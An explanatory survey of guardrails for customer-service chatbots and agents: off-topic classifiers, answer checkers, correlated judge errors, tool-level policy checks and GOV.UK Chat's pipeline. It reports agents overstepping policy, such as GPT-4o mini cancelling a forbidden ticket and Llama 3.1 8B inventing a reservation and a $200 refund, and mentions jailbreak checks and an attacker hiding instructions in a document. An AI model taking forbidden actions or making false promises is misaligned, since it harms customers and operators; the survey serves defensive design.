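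Chua and colleagues also tested the classifiers on three collections of harmful requests, all of which should be off topic for a specialised bot. The cross-encoder, which had scored better on GPT-4o's questions, caught 74–83% of them, while the bi-encoder caught 86–99%. Harmful requests are unusual, so these results don't show how either classifier would handle an ordinary off-topic request, such as help planning a party. The tests were also mainly in English and on single questions with no earlier conversation.

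In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built an off-topic check at the bank JPMorgan Chase for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. One model wrote off-topic questions, and a second tried to tell them apart from real customers' questions. The second model's explanations went into the first model's prompt to make the next batch more realistic. The researchers trained a small Gemma model on 250 real questions and 250 invented ones, then tested it on 200 real questions that people had labelled, 154 on topic and 46 off topic.

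The trained model classified 76% of questions correctly. A program that called every question on topic would have got 77%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Lakara and colleagues also report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for on-topic and off-topic questions, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Calling everything on topic would score 0.44, the same as the untrained Gemma model. The trained model scored 0.66, and GPT-5.2, working from a prompt, scored 0.45.

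These results are far below GovTech's. They are also imprecise because they come from one chatbot and only 46 off-topic questions. Another model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, and a careful engineer might have written one that worked better. But the off-topic questions from the bank's customers may well have been about other banking products, which are much harder to separate from cash management than requests for Python code are.

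### Training the chatbot itself

Instead of adding a classifier, an operator with access to the model can train it to reject everything outside its job. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this. In one experiment, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising news, and reject everything else. Its training included refusals of maths and programming requests. The researchers then tested it on requests of those kinds and on unfamiliar ones, such as biology questions and recipes:

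| Method | Rejects relevant requests | Rejects familiar irrelevant ones | Rejects unfamiliar irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit breaker training leaves the model's internal activity unchanged for relevant requests but pushes it far from its usual pattern for irrelevant ones, so the model can no longer answer those sensibly. A shop would presumably want software to replace the broken text with a polite refusal. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to determine whether the model should answer.

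Fine-tuning made the model better at rejecting familiar requests, but it also made the model accept more unfamiliar ones than it did with the prompt alone. When the researchers swapped the relevant and irrelevant tasks, every trained method rejected more unfamiliar requests than the prompt did (52–96% compared with 28%). Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best when the training data included refusals of many kinds of request.

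They conclude that system prompts are generally inadequate for this job, but their prompt was only two sentences long and their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In OffTopicEval, much longer prompts kept the best models of 2025 on topic, and fine-tuning lowered the scores of both models that Lei and colleagues tried it on. Training may be worthwhile for an operator who has to use a small open model, but a shop that rents a large model through a plugin usually can't train it.

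### Routers, thresholds and another prompt

*Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot* (Shih and Kang, 2025) describes a tourism chatbot for the Taiwanese city of Hsinchu that has two checks before it answers. A language model first sorts each message into tourism, questions about the bot itself, or anything else, and the bot declines the last group. The software then compares each tourism question with the passages it has retrieved. If none has a similarity of at least 0.70, the bot asks the user to clarify.

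The threshold is meant to catch questions that are on topic but that the documents may not answer, but it can't do so reliably. In the crashed helmet example, the bicycle shop's general returns passage scored 0.86, well above the threshold, even though it didn't contain the answer.

A guardrail can itself be a prompted model. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a ready-made one. The operator chooses a model such as GPT-5, describes the permitted subjects in a sentence or two, and sets a confidence threshold (0.7 in OpenAI's example). OpenAI calls effective prompt engineering "essential" for accurate results.

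Such a check still has some advantages over a rule in the chatbot's own prompt. The model makes only one decision, and other software acts on its verdict, so it can't end up writing Python for the customer. But it can misjudge the question, and a vague description of the permitted subjects will cause the same trouble as in a system prompt. GovTech warns that prompted classifiers wrongly flag many valid questions.

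### When few questions are off topic

Half of GovTech's test questions were off topic, but customers' questions are mostly legitimate. Suppose the bicycle shop gets 10,000 questions a day, of which 2% are off topic. Its check catches 95% of those and has a false-positive rate of 3%, which means that it also stops 3% of the legitimate questions. (These figures are invented.)

| | Off topic | Legitimate |
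|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 190 | 294 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,506 |

Of the 484 questions it stops, only 39% are off topic. If $\pi$ is the share of questions that are off topic, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If half the questions were off topic, the same check would have a precision of 97%. The published scores for GovTech's cross-encoder imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. At this shop, its precision would drop from 99% to 67%, even if it classified real questions as accurately as invented ones.

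The figure of 190 also exaggerates the benefit, since the chatbot would have refused many of those questions without the check. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, models told to keep to certain topics did so 97.1% of the time. At that rate, the shop's bot would answer only about six of the 200 off-topic questions without the check. The check would therefore prevent at most six off-topic answers a day while turning away up to 294 customers. It is more useful when the chatbot runs on a weaker model. With Llama-3.1 8B, which answered three-quarters of the plain exam questions in OffTopicEval, the check could prevent about 140 off-topic answers a day.

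The shop could make mistakes less harmful by having the bot ask what the customer means instead of refusing. It could also raise the probability threshold at which the check stops a question, which would let through more legitimate questions but also more off-topic ones. Chua and colleagues report that operators typically set this threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. They also suggest running a fast classifier on every question and a more accurate one only when the fast one is uncertain.

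### Checking an answer claim by claim

A check on answers has to compare what the chatbot wrote with the passages it was given. Software usually splits the answer into separate claims first, because an otherwise correct reply can contain one wrong detail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a reply that said a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source mentioned the 15 years but not the date of the arrest.

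In their system, a simple program splits the reply, and a language model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the source supports each claim. The software uses the probabilities of those two words:

$$P(\text{support})=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

A claim fails if the result is below 0.5. The sentence about the arrest got 0.00. The program had left the date and the prison term in one claim, so deleting it also removed the correct prison term. Another version of the system had a model rewrite the claim, which kept the 15-year term and dropped the date.

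Mulakkayala and colleagues tested the claim checker on replies in which people had marked every unsupported passage. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged were supported. It wrongly flagged about 27% of the supported claims. If such errors were independent, a reply with eight supported claims would have a $1-0.73^8$, or about 92%, chance of at least one false alarm. In the test, the software altered a similar share, 83.5%, of the 176 replies that people had marked as free of errors.

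A cheaper check had first picked out suspicious replies, which limited the number of false alarms. It passed 1,581 of 1,757 clean replies but missed 203 of the 943 that contained an error. False alarms matter to any operator that blocks or edits replies, and *Output guardrails*, by the developers of GOV.UK Chat, notes the same risk.

### DoorDash's support assistant

DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses a chatbot to help its drivers when something goes wrong with a delivery. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software summarises the driver's problem, finds similar past cases, and gives the model the help articles that go with them. The model's replies still sometimes departed from the articles, often because its training data contained outdated or false information about DoorDash.

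DoorDash first tried a sophisticated check on every reply and found it too slow and expensive. It then split the check into two stages. First, a cheap program compares the reply with sections of the article and approves it if they are similar enough. Otherwise, a language model uses the articles and the conversation to judge whether the reply is grounded, fits the conversation and follows company policy. When a reply fails, the system can try again or pass the driver to a human agent.

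This order saves money and reduces false alarms, because DoorDash blocks a good reply only if both stages reject it. If the similarity test flagged 30% of good replies and the model rejected 10% of those, DoorDash would lose only 3%. Bad replies benefit too, since each needs the approval of only one stage. If the similarity test approved 20% of them and the model approved 10% of the rest, 28% would reach drivers, more than with either check alone. (All these rates are invented.)

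Similarity is a weak test of truth. The sentence "Helmets can go back within 60 days" differs from the correct one by a single number, so it would probably pass a similarity check, and the language model that might have caught the error would never check it. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) add in *Grounding Probes* that surface checks miss paraphrased fabrications. A simple program that flags numbers and dates missing from the source would catch the 60 in most cases. Mulakkayala and colleagues run such a program on their rewritten claims.

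DoorDash also uses an LLM judge, which grades conversations instead of blocking replies. Staff first read thousands of transcripts and chose five things to measure, including whether the search found the right article and whether the answer was accurate. The judge looks for common problems, and people regularly check its grades against random samples. These reviews can reveal faults that a check on single replies can't fix, such as a missing or misleading help article. When an engineer changes a prompt, the company runs a set of tests and rejects the change if any test fails.

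Jia and colleagues report that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe breaches of company rules by 99%. They don't give the original rates, so a 90% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. They also don't say how many conversations the figures are based on, how they counted hallucinations, how many good replies the guardrail blocked, or how many drivers it passed to human agents. The last number matters because a system could eliminate the chatbot's hallucinations by passing every driver to a person.

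The reductions are plausible, but another company couldn't use them to predict its own results. DoorDash has since described this assistant as an early solution, so its current one may work differently.

### How good answer checkers are

Tests with planted errors can make a checker look nearly perfect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared results on wrong answers that a model wrote on purpose with results on errors that models made naturally. A small model trained as a checker had an F1 score of 0.996 on the planted errors and about 0.67 on the natural ones.

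Simply prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each answer worked about as well on natural errors. On the researchers' own collection, it caught 82% of the faulty answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were fine. Prompt engineering didn't improve its F1 score, which was 0.694 with the basic prompt, 0.692 with examples of past mistakes added, and 0.670 after an automatic tool rewrote the prompt. The score also fell from 0.71 for passages under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, so giving a chatbot more text can make its answers harder to check.

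At those rates, the checker would wrongly flag about 29% of correct answers. If a shop's chatbot gave 10,000 answers a day and 5% were faulty, the checker would stop about 410 faulty answers and 2,750 correct ones. These figures are probably too pessimistic for current systems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and the researchers selected questions likely to produce errors. Still, an operator should test a checker on the errors its chatbot makes in normal use before letting it block anything.

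People should label those errors. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from a language model, the F1 score of the version with added examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929. The score rose without any improvement in the checker, which had made many of the same mistakes as the model that supplied the labels.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose the bicycle shop runs two checks on every answer, each of which misses 10% of errors, and sends the answer only if both approve it. If the checks failed independently, an error would get past both of them 1% of the time. For checks with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the general formula is

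$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and, when the miss rates are equal, 1 if both checks always miss the same errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, which is essentially a claim checker's job. The average correlation was 0.39. If the errors of the shop's two checks were correlated that strongly, 4.5% of errors would get past both, more than four times as many as multiplying their miss rates suggests.

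Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of $k$ models is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For the nine models this comes to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, but on two other datasets the best model beat the panel. People also disagreed on many of the items, so the models' errors may be less correlated on facts as clear as the length of a returns period.

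Choosing models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

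A chatbot and the model that checks it can make the same mistake. If both have learned in training that shops usually allow 30 days for returns, both may overlook a line that gives 14 days for sale items. Looking for contradictions among several models' answers may not help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same mistake, their answers don't contradict each other.

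Checks that work in different ways are more likely to catch different errors. A program that compares numbers, for example, is not influenced by what shops usually do. Rathmayr and colleagues took another approach, training a simple classifier to recognise unsupported replies from the internal activity of a separate model as it processes the passages, the question and the answer. They measured how often a checker ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For all four models they tried, the classifier scored at least 0.166 higher than the same model did when asked outright. The method works even if the operator rents the chatbot's model, since the classifier reads a different one.

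### What the checks cost in delay

A check on questions can be almost instant. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that sort questions into law, finance, health or none of these. A small classifier based only on which words occur scored 88% and took less than 0.004 seconds. Language models scored up to 91%, but took 0.06 seconds on a local machine and 0.67 over the internet.

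More elaborate checks can take longer than writing the answer. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports that light classifiers took under 0.1 seconds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 7.88 seconds when it reasoned before deciding. In the Hsinchu chatbot, retrieval raised the average response time from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds, and the full set of checks raised it to 3.2.

An operator can hide the delay from checking a question by running the check while the chatbot writes its answer. A check on the whole answer has to wait until the chatbot finishes, so the customer can't read the words as they appear. Running a quick check first keeps most waits short. DoorDash does this in a separate system that screens messages between drivers and customers. According to InfoQ (2026), most messages there clear in under 0.3 seconds, and flagged ones may take up to three seconds.

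If the support assistant rejects a reply and tries again, the driver has to wait for a second answer and a second check. Jia and colleagues call this delay a notable drawback. Since relatively few replies fail, they recommend passing the affected drivers to a human agent instead of retrying.

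## Limiting what a service chatbot can output or do

Many service chatbots also cancel bookings, change addresses and issue refunds. Developers call such a chatbot an agent. It acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function in the operator's software and gives details such as a reservation number. The software runs the function and puts the result in the context window. The operator can block any action in this software, whatever the model has written, because every action goes through it.

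### Simulated service desks

Sierra, the company behind Gap's chatbot, created *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of such agents. It simulates an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each simulated company's policy is the agent's system prompt. A second model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read and change invented records. It solves the task only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain any figures the customer needed.

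The best model at the time, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's retail score fell only to 56.8%, so it had mostly succeeded through common sense. Its airline score fell to 10.8%, because common sense isn't enough to work out rules such as an airline's baggage allowances. GPT-3.5 scored about the same on the airline tasks with the policy (10.8%) as without it (9.6%).

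Models have since improved greatly. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to many models, continuously runs the airline tasks from a successor, τ²-bench. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page listed GPT-5.1 first, with 80.0%, and the next four entries scored between 79.2% and 79.5%. GPT-5.1 is about a year old and the top scores are nearly identical, so the test may no longer distinguish the best models. Some remaining failures may also come from flaws in the test. According to *J-tau* (2026), the τ-bench family still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one right outcome.

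The scores can also overstate a model's ability. When the right response is to refuse, an agent passes if it changes nothing, even if it would refuse every other customer too. And *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that customers played by a model are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

A newer banking test is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the short policy with about 700 linked documents that the agent has to search. The average task requires information from 18.6 of them. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page, the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Qwen3.8 Max now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, at 51.3%. Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty. In March, the best score was only about 40% even when the researchers gave the agent exactly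 the documents it needed.

### Eight attempts at the same task

An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and succeeds on $c$ of them, the estimate for that task is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

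The pass^k score is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result is $0.9^8\approx 0.43$.

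An average score of 90% gives a pass^8 of 43% only if all tasks are equally hard. An agent that always solved nine tasks in ten and always failed the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-4o's retail score of 61.2% would give a pass^8 of 2% if all tasks were equally hard, but the measured figure was just under 25% because it could solve some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

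Operators would prefer an agent that fails consistently on the same requests to one that fails unpredictably, because they can find those requests in testing and send them to staff. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 47.5% on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3's average was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it solved just 17.6% of the tasks on all 20.

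### Moving a rule into the refund tool

In one of OpenRouter's examples, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket. She bought it more than 24 hours ago without insurance, so the policy forbids cancelling it. GPT-4o mini refused in one run, but in another it looked up the same reservation, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund.

The cancellation tool let this happen. The airline's policy describes the rules for cancelling and adds that "the API does not check these for the agent". (An API is the set of functions a program offers to other programs.) The retail tools are stricter. The exchange tool looks up the order's status and returns an error if the order hasn't arrived yet.

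The airline could put its cancellation rule in the tool in the same way. Before cancelling, the tool would read the reservation and check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. It would then check that at least one of these conditions holds:

- The customer booked within the past 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The ticket is in business class.
- The customer has insurance and a reason that it covers.

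The basic economy ticket meets none of them, so the tool would return an error every time the model called it, however the customer phrased her request. The reply could still include a false promise of $208, since the check doesn't control what the model writes. But the error message would be in the context window when the model wrote its reply, which makes a false promise less likely.

The last condition is harder to check. The database shows whether a customer has insurance, but only the customer can say whether she is ill. The tool has to rely on the reason the model passes on, which may misstate what she said or be made up.

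*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested hand-written checks that read the database before each change and either allow the change or refuse it with a reason. Four such checks raised GPT-4o mini's score on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

### Translating a whole policy

Writing every check by hand takes time, so several groups have used a model to translate the policy into checks. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) split the τ²-bench policies into clauses and had a model turn each clause into rules for particular tools. The model could choose only from a list of conditions people had written in advance, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The model did this five times. A program repaired or discarded defective rules and kept those that appeared in most of the attempts. Ten rules remained for the airline and five for the shop.

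They then ran an agent based on a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, with and without these rules. To avoid grading the rules against themselves, they counted violations with a separate set of hand-written ones:

| | Airline, no checks | Airline, checks | Retail, no checks | Retail, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
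| Tasks solved | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks solved without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the checks, the airline agent made a third as many changes but solved no fewer tasks, because most of the blocked changes would have been wrong. The retail agent stayed almost as active and broke the policy far less often. The small differences in tasks solved on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the airline agent's gain in solving a task two, three or four times in a row was too large to be due to chance.

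Most of the blocked actions were changes that the customer had not confirmed. The original scoring does not penalize these if the change itself is right, so 52 of the 239 retail successes without checks included a violation. The number of violations depends on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" covers several announced changes, the violation rates without checks drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop.

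Some instructions were mistranslated into rules. "Authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. A program can detect the first error from the list of tools because the rule contradicts itself. The second rule is logically sound but has the wrong meaning, and Yu and colleagues found it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

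Other rules could not be translated. For example, the policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says yes, and a simple program can't tell whether a message did so. The translated retail rules also left out two clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Violations of these two clauses account for 21 of the 40 that remained. The method checks only tool calls, so it doesn't cover rules about what the agent may say, such as the ban on subjective recommendations.

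An operator could have a second model read the conversation before each change, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) does. The second model can judge whether the agent listed the details, but it can be wrong. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this method, the simulated conversations took 74% longer to run, while their own checks took microseconds.

A strict check can also block legitimate requests. In a separate banking test, Yu and colleagues' rules allowed payments only to recipients the customer had named or paid before. The rules stopped every payment to an attacker who had hidden instructions in a document, but they also stopped a customer from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only on the bill.

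Two other studies support the approach. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model translated the airline policy into 16 rules in one attempt, and the rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five Qwen models. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checks and none with them. The software blocks every call that its version of the policy forbids, so the zero was guaranteed and doesn't show that this version matches the written policy.

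Sankar and colleagues also found that four of the five models solved more tasks when the error message identified the rule they had broken than when the software simply refused. An operator who moves a rule into software therefore still needs to write an error message that explains the rule to the model.

### Giving forbidden words zero probability

Software can limit a chatbot's words as well as its actions. A prompt can only make an unwanted reply less likely, but constrained decoding can rule it out. At each step, the software works out which tokens the required format permits, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

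$$P_{\text{new}}(t)=\begin{cases}P(t)/Z & \text{if the format permits }t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability the model originally gave to the permitted tokens. A common format is JSON, which stores data in named fields, such as "days" with the value 30. After the name "days", the software might permit only 14, 30 or 60.

Suppose a customer asks the bicycle shop about refunds on custom-built bikes, for which it has no written rule. The model gives "30-day refund" a probability of 0.2, "60-day refund" 0.1 and "unknown" 0.7. (These figures are invented, and each answer counts as one token for simplicity.) If the format permits only the two refund periods, $Z=0.3$ and the probabilities become

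$$\frac{0.2}{0.3}\approx 0.67\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.33$$

The bot now promises a 30-day refund two-thirds of the time and a 60-day refund otherwise. At temperature 0, it promises 30 days every time. Without the format, the model would most likely have given the right answer. The format turned that answer into a false one that looks valid in the shop's records.

Every such field therefore needs an "unknown" option. This option makes an honest answer possible, but the model may still pick another value, which is the problem of abstention again. If the software has access to the probabilities, it could also treat a low $Z$ as a warning. A value of 0.3 means that, without the constraint, the model would probably have written something the format forbids.

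### Do formats make models reason worse?

Researchers have disagreed about how output formats affect reasoning since 2024, when Tam and colleagues found that models solved fewer problems when reasoning inside a JSON format than when reasoning freely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute in *Constrained Decoding*. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a narrow format with no room for reasoning limits what a model can work out. In 2026, Reddy and colleagues argued that the forced format causes the loss by pushing the model away from text it would normally write, while Lee and colleagues attributed most of the loss to the prompt's formatting instructions. Others objected that the comparisons were unfair because the constrained and free versions used different prompts.

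Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't reduce the chance of the right answer if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the format permits that answer. This is because $Z$ in the formula above is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability of a permitted token. The proof doesn't apply to the bicycle shop, whose format excluded the right answer.

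They also tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. It first reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the final answer with or without constraints. With identical reasoning, constraining the answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points for all six models compared. Across all the tests, excluding invalid answers improved results by up to 17.4%.

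Putting the reasoning inside JSON gave mixed results. Compared with free reasoning and an unconstrained answer, it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score from 84.1% to 71.6% but raised Qwen3 8B's from 69.4% to 78.4%. The JSON scores also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The evidence now suggests that blocking invalid tokens does little harm by itself, but that asking for a format can hurt if it changes how the model reasons. A cautious operator can let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only the final answer. The tests used letter puzzles and maths problems with fairly small models, so the operator should still compare both versions on its own questions.

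### From free text to approved answers

Operators can choose how much of the reply the model writes. The table compares four options for the bicycle shop:

| The model produces | What the software can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Nothing about the content | Any sentence may be false or off topic |
| Fixed fields, such as a returns period of 14, 30 or 60 days or "unknown" | The reply contains only permitted fields and values | The value may be wrong |
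| The identifier of a retrieved passage | The passage exists and came from the shop's documents | It may be outdated or not answer the question |
| The number of an approved answer | A person approved every word the customer reads | The model may pick the wrong answer, or the approved answer may be false |

GOV.UK Chat uses fixed fields for its structured answers, but this format does not restrict what the model writes in a field that accepts any text. If the shop adds such a field for an "explanation", the model can put a false promise or a Python program in it and still follow the format.

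If the software lets the model cite only the identifiers of passages it has just retrieved, the model can't cite a page that doesn't exist. It can still misstate what the passage says. New York's chatbot told an employer to take some of its workers' tips and linked to a real page about reporting tips. The shop's software could prevent such misstatements by showing the passage itself instead of the model's summary, but customers would then have to read the policy's original wording and might see the returns rule without its exception.

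If a bot can give only approved answers, the shop's staff can read everything it could tell a customer before it goes online. A bot that chooses among 40 such answers can't write code or make up a 60-day returns period. It can still choose the wrong answer, such as the general one about returns for a customer whose helmet has been in a crash, so the list needs an answer that says the bot can't help and gives the shop's phone number. Staff can also approve an answer that is false. Air Canada's false refund rule may well have been a prewritten answer.

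The shop can also insert data into approved text. For the answer "You can return this item until [date]", software can calculate the date from the order record and the product's returns period. The model only has to pick the answer and identify the order. If the date is wrong, either the model identified the wrong order or there is an error in the record or the code, and staff can check each of these.

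These guarantees make the chatbot less flexible. Forty approved answers may cover most questions at a bicycle shop, but they can't cover how three clauses of an airline's policy apply to one family's trip. An operator can use approved answers for refunds and warranties, where a false promise is expensive, and let the chatbot write its own answers to other questions.

### When no permitted action fits

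Agents can invent actions much as they invent facts. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that conflicts with the agent's instructions, with what it has already done, or with what it can currently observe, such as clicking a button that isn't on the page. An action can be wrong without being hallucinated, for instance if the agent doesn't know how a program works.

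Such errors are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different path each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved the whole situation just before a likely mistake, gave it to each model, and asked only for the next action. An LLM judge then decided whether that action fitted the situation. The tests cover six kinds of problem, including questions outside the agent's task and goals it cannot achieve. Zhang and colleagues report that even the leading models of the time still hallucinated actions, and that the gap between open and closed models was smaller than expected.

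In one out-of-scope case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Sarah for permission to delete some files. She asked a question that the agent had no information about, and it replied "1-2 weeks". A check on the tool call would have allowed this reply, since the agent was permitted to message Sarah and the reply was valid text. To catch it, a check would have to compare the claim with the information the agent had.

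In another case, an agent had to send two employees messages about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, the switch failed, and it sent Mark's password to Mike. A tool that required a recipient's name with every message would have helped, because the recipient wouldn't depend on which chat was open.

An agent may also react badly when a tool rejects its request. In one of OpenRouter's examples, a customer wanted to remove a passenger from a booking, which the airline's policy forbids. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, first tried to change a reservation it had made up for a passenger called John Doe. It then found the real booking, but the tool rejected its request because the number of passengers didn't match. The model sent the identical request four more times, invented a birth date for the second passenger, and quoted a $200 refund that didn't exist, even though all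 its tool calls were in the correct format.

The software protected the booking, but the customer still got a false promise and no help. Agents need a permitted action for requests they can't fulfil, just as a field needs an "unknown" option. τ-bench includes a tool that transfers the customer to a person. The operator's software can also make the transfer after, say, two identical refusals, so the transfer doesn't depend on the model recognising that it is stuck.

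## GOV.UK Chat: several controls in one system

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, combines a prompt with retrieval, separate checks and a fixed set of response types. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services, but it can't change a record or submit a form. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 and later ran two public pilots. It added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched it on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users by then (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), but they have to opt in to use the chatbot.

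### One question, step by step

Suppose a parent asks, "I earn £99,000 and my pay is going up by £1,000. Can I still get Tax-Free Childcare?" The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the main steps the system takes to handle such a question. A technical record that DSIT, the government's technology department, published in October 2025 adds details about the version in the app pilot, though some may have changed since.

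The question first goes through ordinary software, which rejects it if it contains a pattern typical of personal data, such as an @ sign in the middle of unbroken text or 16 digits in a row. A salary doesn't match these patterns, so the parent's question passes.

A language model then checks whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, which means tricking a chatbot into giving an answer its operator doesn't allow. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes this check as a separate call to the model that returns only a pass or a fail.

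The next step is the question router. The model chooses from a fixed set of response types, each defined as a tool. Greetings and requests for advice each get their own type of reply, while questions that government guidance can answer go on to the search. Software fixes the options, but the model can still pick the wrong one. The parent's question is a borderline case, because "Can I still get" could be a request for personal advice or a question about the rules.

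The search works much as it did in New York and Alaska. It covers about 100,000 pages (80,000 according to the launch publicity) of the more than 700,000 on gov.uk. Software splits these pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages and keeps the headings with each one, so a passage about an exception should still show which rule it belongs to. The software also adjusts the ranking by document type to favour current and relevant guidance. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the search index. This prevents the index from keeping an old copy, but it doesn't help if the page itself is out of date.

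The collection leaves out the detailed manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, therefore warns that the chatbot may not suit complex tax questions.

A Claude model from Anthropic then writes the answer. In the system prompt, the team tells it to rely only on the supplied guidance, to ignore what it learned in training, and to write in gov.uk's style. The model receives the passages in JSON, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. It also replies in JSON and lists the pages it used, which the team says avoids invented links. The team doesn't say whether it enforces this format through constrained decoding or only requests it in the prompt.

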